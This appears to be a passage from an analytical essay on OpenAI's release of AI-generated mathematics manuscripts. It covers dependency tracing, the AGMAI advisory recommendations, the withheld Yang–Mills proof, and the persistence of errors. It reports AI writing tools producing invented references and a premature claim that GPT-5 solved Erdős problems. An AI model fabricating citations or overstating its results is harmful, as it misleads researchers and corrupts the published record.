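Suppose paper A proves two lemmas. Paper B uses Lemma 1, and paper C uses Lemma 2. Papers D and E both use C's main theorem, but E also gives a second proof that doesn't. Paper F mentions A in a remark.

```
A, Lemma 1 ──→ B
A, Lemma 2 ──→ C ──→ D
               └───→ E ←── second proof
```

Suppose someone finds an error in Lemma 2. They can trace its effects by marking every result that depends on Lemma 2, then every result that depends on any of those, until there are no more to mark. A result stays unmarked if it has another complete proof.

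| Paper | What it uses | Status after Lemma 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| B | Lemma 1 | Unaffected |
| C | Lemma 2 | Proof incomplete |
| D | C's main theorem | Proof incomplete |
| E | C's main theorem, in one of two proofs | Theorem still proved |
| F | Nothing | Unaffected |

A theorem marked "proof incomplete" may still be true. If someone repairs Lemma 2 or finds a way around it, the mark can be removed.

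A list of references is a poor substitute for this table. Papers B, C and F cite A, so a reader who relied on citations would suspect B and F needlessly and miss D, which cites only C.

Xie's survey found real cases of each kind. One OpenAI manuscript, on the Hodge conjecture for a class of geometric objects, refers to another family only in a remark. The paper on the zeta function cites another OpenAI paper that it doesn't use. The four-dimensional Kakeya paper cites OpenAI's three-dimensional one for a lemma that comes from other researchers, so an error in the three-dimensional paper needn't affect the four-dimensional one.

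One manuscript claims that no computer program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. According to Xie, the proof needs results from two other topics in the OpenAI release. One of these, a number theory theorem called Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2, relies on an August 2026 preprint by Thorne that had not been peer reviewed. An error in that preprint could therefore undermine the manuscript's claim, even if the manuscript does not cite it. Xie recorded no Lean proof for either OpenAI result.

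Papers outside the repository can also depend on its results. Xie used one manuscript's lemma about the size of circuits with three layers of logic gates to derive a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. If the lemma is wrong, Xie's proof fails too, but OpenAI's list of dependencies wouldn't show that. Stable identifiers would help by letting people search for outside papers that cite the lemma.

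The survey's account of these dependencies may also contain errors, because an AI model read each family for it and Xie did not compile any of the Lean code. The table marks only two of the 38 main results as clearly depending on other OpenAI papers, although several companion papers and corollaries do too. Because Xie chose the families for their prominence, dependencies may be more or less common in the rest of the release.

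### The Advisory Group's recommendations

OpenAI set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) in September, after mathematicians objected to how it announced its Navier–Stokes proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the company wanted help reviewing and sharing new results, but said the group would not advise on the pace of its internal work.

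AGMAI published recommendations for all AI laboratories on 29 September, a week before the release. It had asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. The first recommendation is to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use. The others cover what laboratories should do if they continue anyway.

OpenAI says it drew on this advice. Its release met some of the recommendations only in part and others not at all:

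| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state each paper's formalization status | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of main results, with an incomplete catalogue | Partly |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose the problems | Gave the total number attempted | Partly |
| Publish the prompts | Did not publish them | No |
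| Name the model | Did not name it | No |
| Summarize the model's reasoning | Published summaries for some results | Partly |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average, equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Mostly not |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository | No |
| Provide persistent identifiers and record changes | Set out procedures for citations and revisions | At least partly |

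Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later checked the Riemann files, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, according to Infobae. Readers can't judge from the total alone whether those problems were harder than the solved ones or about as hard. It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model had posed some of them itself, because these were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

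The missing prompts make the company's account of its method hard to check. A prompt might contain only the problem, or it might also include a suggested approach that makes the solution much easier to find. Engadget quotes Sutherland as saying that claims about solving problems with a single agent should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

The independent repository that AGMAI requested would help most with later corrections. While OpenAI controls the record, it decides which objections lead to a notice and how the notice describes the error. An outside repository could record changes whether or not the company liked them, and AGMAI says letting readers comment there would be particularly useful. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI is still looking into alternatives hosted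 by the mathematical community.

AGMAI also suggests publishing a machine-readable file that matches each theorem in a paper to its formal version. Such a file could have shown immediately which Lean proofs covered only a corollary or a supporting lemma.

AGMAI also recommends that laboratories search for earlier work and write readable proofs themselves, instead of leaving this to mathematicians. The papers varied in quality. According to Infobae, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before, while Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop". For about ten of the 38 families, Xie names closely related earlier work that the manuscripts didn't cite.

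AGMAI was involved but had not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times. Engadget described the results as confirmed by the group, so someone who read only that article could easily think that a panel of mathematicians had checked the proofs.

### Publish everything, or the verified results first?

Much of the case for early release comes from the mathematicians' complaints. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems but didn't say which ones, and mathematicians objected that they couldn't check claims without proofs. AGMAI then asked laboratories to release significant results as soon as possible. It accepts that formalization may take too long, and says they should then release the paper and state its status clearly. Early release also lets specialists look for errors in their own fields and start using ideas that seem sound,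 as Xie did.

Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the release as the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result.

According to Infobae, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first because mathematicians are so sceptical about AI. This would have delayed more than half of the main results, including the claim about polynomial equations. It would also have spared readers many of the errors, since a proof with a fatal sign error shouldn't pass Lean unless the formal version differs from the written one.

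The two approaches would differ little if everyone paid attention to verification labels, because readers could sort the manuscripts themselves. But experiments have found that people often overlook flags or don't act on them. That favours Townsend's proposal, which doesn't depend on readers noticing a label. Mathematicians may well be more careful than the participants in those experiments, though, and they lose more by waiting for a useful idea.

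The most serious charge is that OpenAI shifted checking to experts it doesn't pay. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, made a version of this complaint two days after the release. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the association said mathematicians had not asked for the work and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. The association called the release of so many files a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

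If 58% of the 372 families lack a Lean proof and a specialist needs one week to check each, checking them all would take about 216 weeks, or more than four years of one person's time. Many would probably take longer than a week, since some manuscripts run to 170 pages or more. Famous problems will attract volunteers, but manuscripts on less famous ones may go unread for years.

OpenAI replies that it described the manuscripts as raw data, warned about errors, welcomes peer review and will keep adding corrections and Lean proofs. It has also promised to support workshops and conferences, and to improve the writing and citations in future releases. The warnings are a good answer to any charge that it concealed the risk of errors, but not to the complaint about unpaid work, because they don't help anyone do the checking. Workshops could help, but OpenAI gave no dates when it announced them.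 AGMAI wants laboratories to provide the money and existing nonprofit organisations to decide how to spend it, so that a company doesn't choose which of its own results get attention.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with its next major result. On 26 October it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind modern particle physics, but showed it only to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a rigorous proof that such a theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

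Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) reports that the text ran to 1,147 pages and that OpenAI asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form and lead the committee. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to the announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models produced the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September. The company delayed releasing it because it was long and complex, and finished the Lean version on 16 October.

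The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, 15 days after the announcement, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Five people could hardly have checked 1,147 pages line by line in that time, so they probably relied heavily on the Lean proof, unless they had seen the text earlier. This could still be a sound approach, because if Lean has checked the steps, experts can concentrate on whether the formal statement expresses the intended physics.

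Because OpenAI withheld the proof, it was hard for outsiders to know what the company was claiming. The blog post notes that the announcement mentioned "existence" but not the mass gap, and its writer first thought the claim might cover only a small region of space. After a reader's comment, the writer concluded that OpenAI was apparently claiming the existence half of the prize problem. The announcement also mentioned a proof for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, dated 18 September. The quoted text reports a finished Lean version only for Yang–Mills, so the two proofs may not have been verified to the same degree.

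AGMAI called for the details to be released immediately. A committee's approval doesn't let other people test the argument, build on it or judge who deserves credit. Credit matters here because the key insights appear to have come from human physicists, according to Mint.

A mistake in the October manuscripts could mislead readers before anyone noticed it, but any specialist could find it and readers can see the correction. The withheld proof could mislead far fewer people if it contained a mistake, but only the committee and OpenAI could look for one. If they found and repaired it, outsiders might never learn which parts had been weak.

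The committee approach is also too slow for large releases. If one committee spent 15 days on each of the 372 October families, it would need about 15 years. The approach makes more sense for a few major results, preferably with a fixed date for publishing the text whatever the committee decides.

### Errors that outlive their source

A correction may not reach people who learned about a result elsewhere. In October 2025, for example, Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts after Thomas Bloom objected that the solutions were already in the literature.

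Deleting a post stops it from misleading new readers directly, but screenshots, news stories and other people's summaries remain. Anyone who follows a link from one of these finds a missing page and no explanation. Withdrawing the manuscripts worked better, because a reader who looks one up will see why it failed. Correcting the post about the Erdős claim in place, with the original wording still visible, would also have shown readers what was wrong.

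The claim was also hard to correct because GPT-5 did find solutions, though in existing papers. A short correction calling the claim false could lead people to overlook a useful result about literature search.

Invented references can last even longer, because they become part of the published record. Maxim Topaz and colleagues found them in one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch. The sharpest increase came in mid-2024, when AI writing tools were becoming popular. The timing suggests that these tools caused much of the rise, but it doesn't prove that one produced any particular reference.

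Once a journal has published a false reference, fixing the model that generated it doesn't remove it. Other researchers may copy the reference without looking for the paper, and each new citation makes it look more genuine. Retracting the first article doesn't automatically correct the articles that copied the reference.

Journals can also be slow to act. In May 2026, the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial by its own editors in which at least nine of the 31 references cited nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or author names. The publisher retracted it about six months later, on 12 November, after the editors failed to explain the errors adequately. In contrast, OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts within a day, although it had published 722 at once.

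Fabricated references are easier to find than most errors, since checking whether a paper exists doesn't require understanding its argument. Topaz's team used AI to separate invented references from real ones with formatting mistakes. Journals could run a similar check before publication, so that authors can remove false references before anyone copies them.
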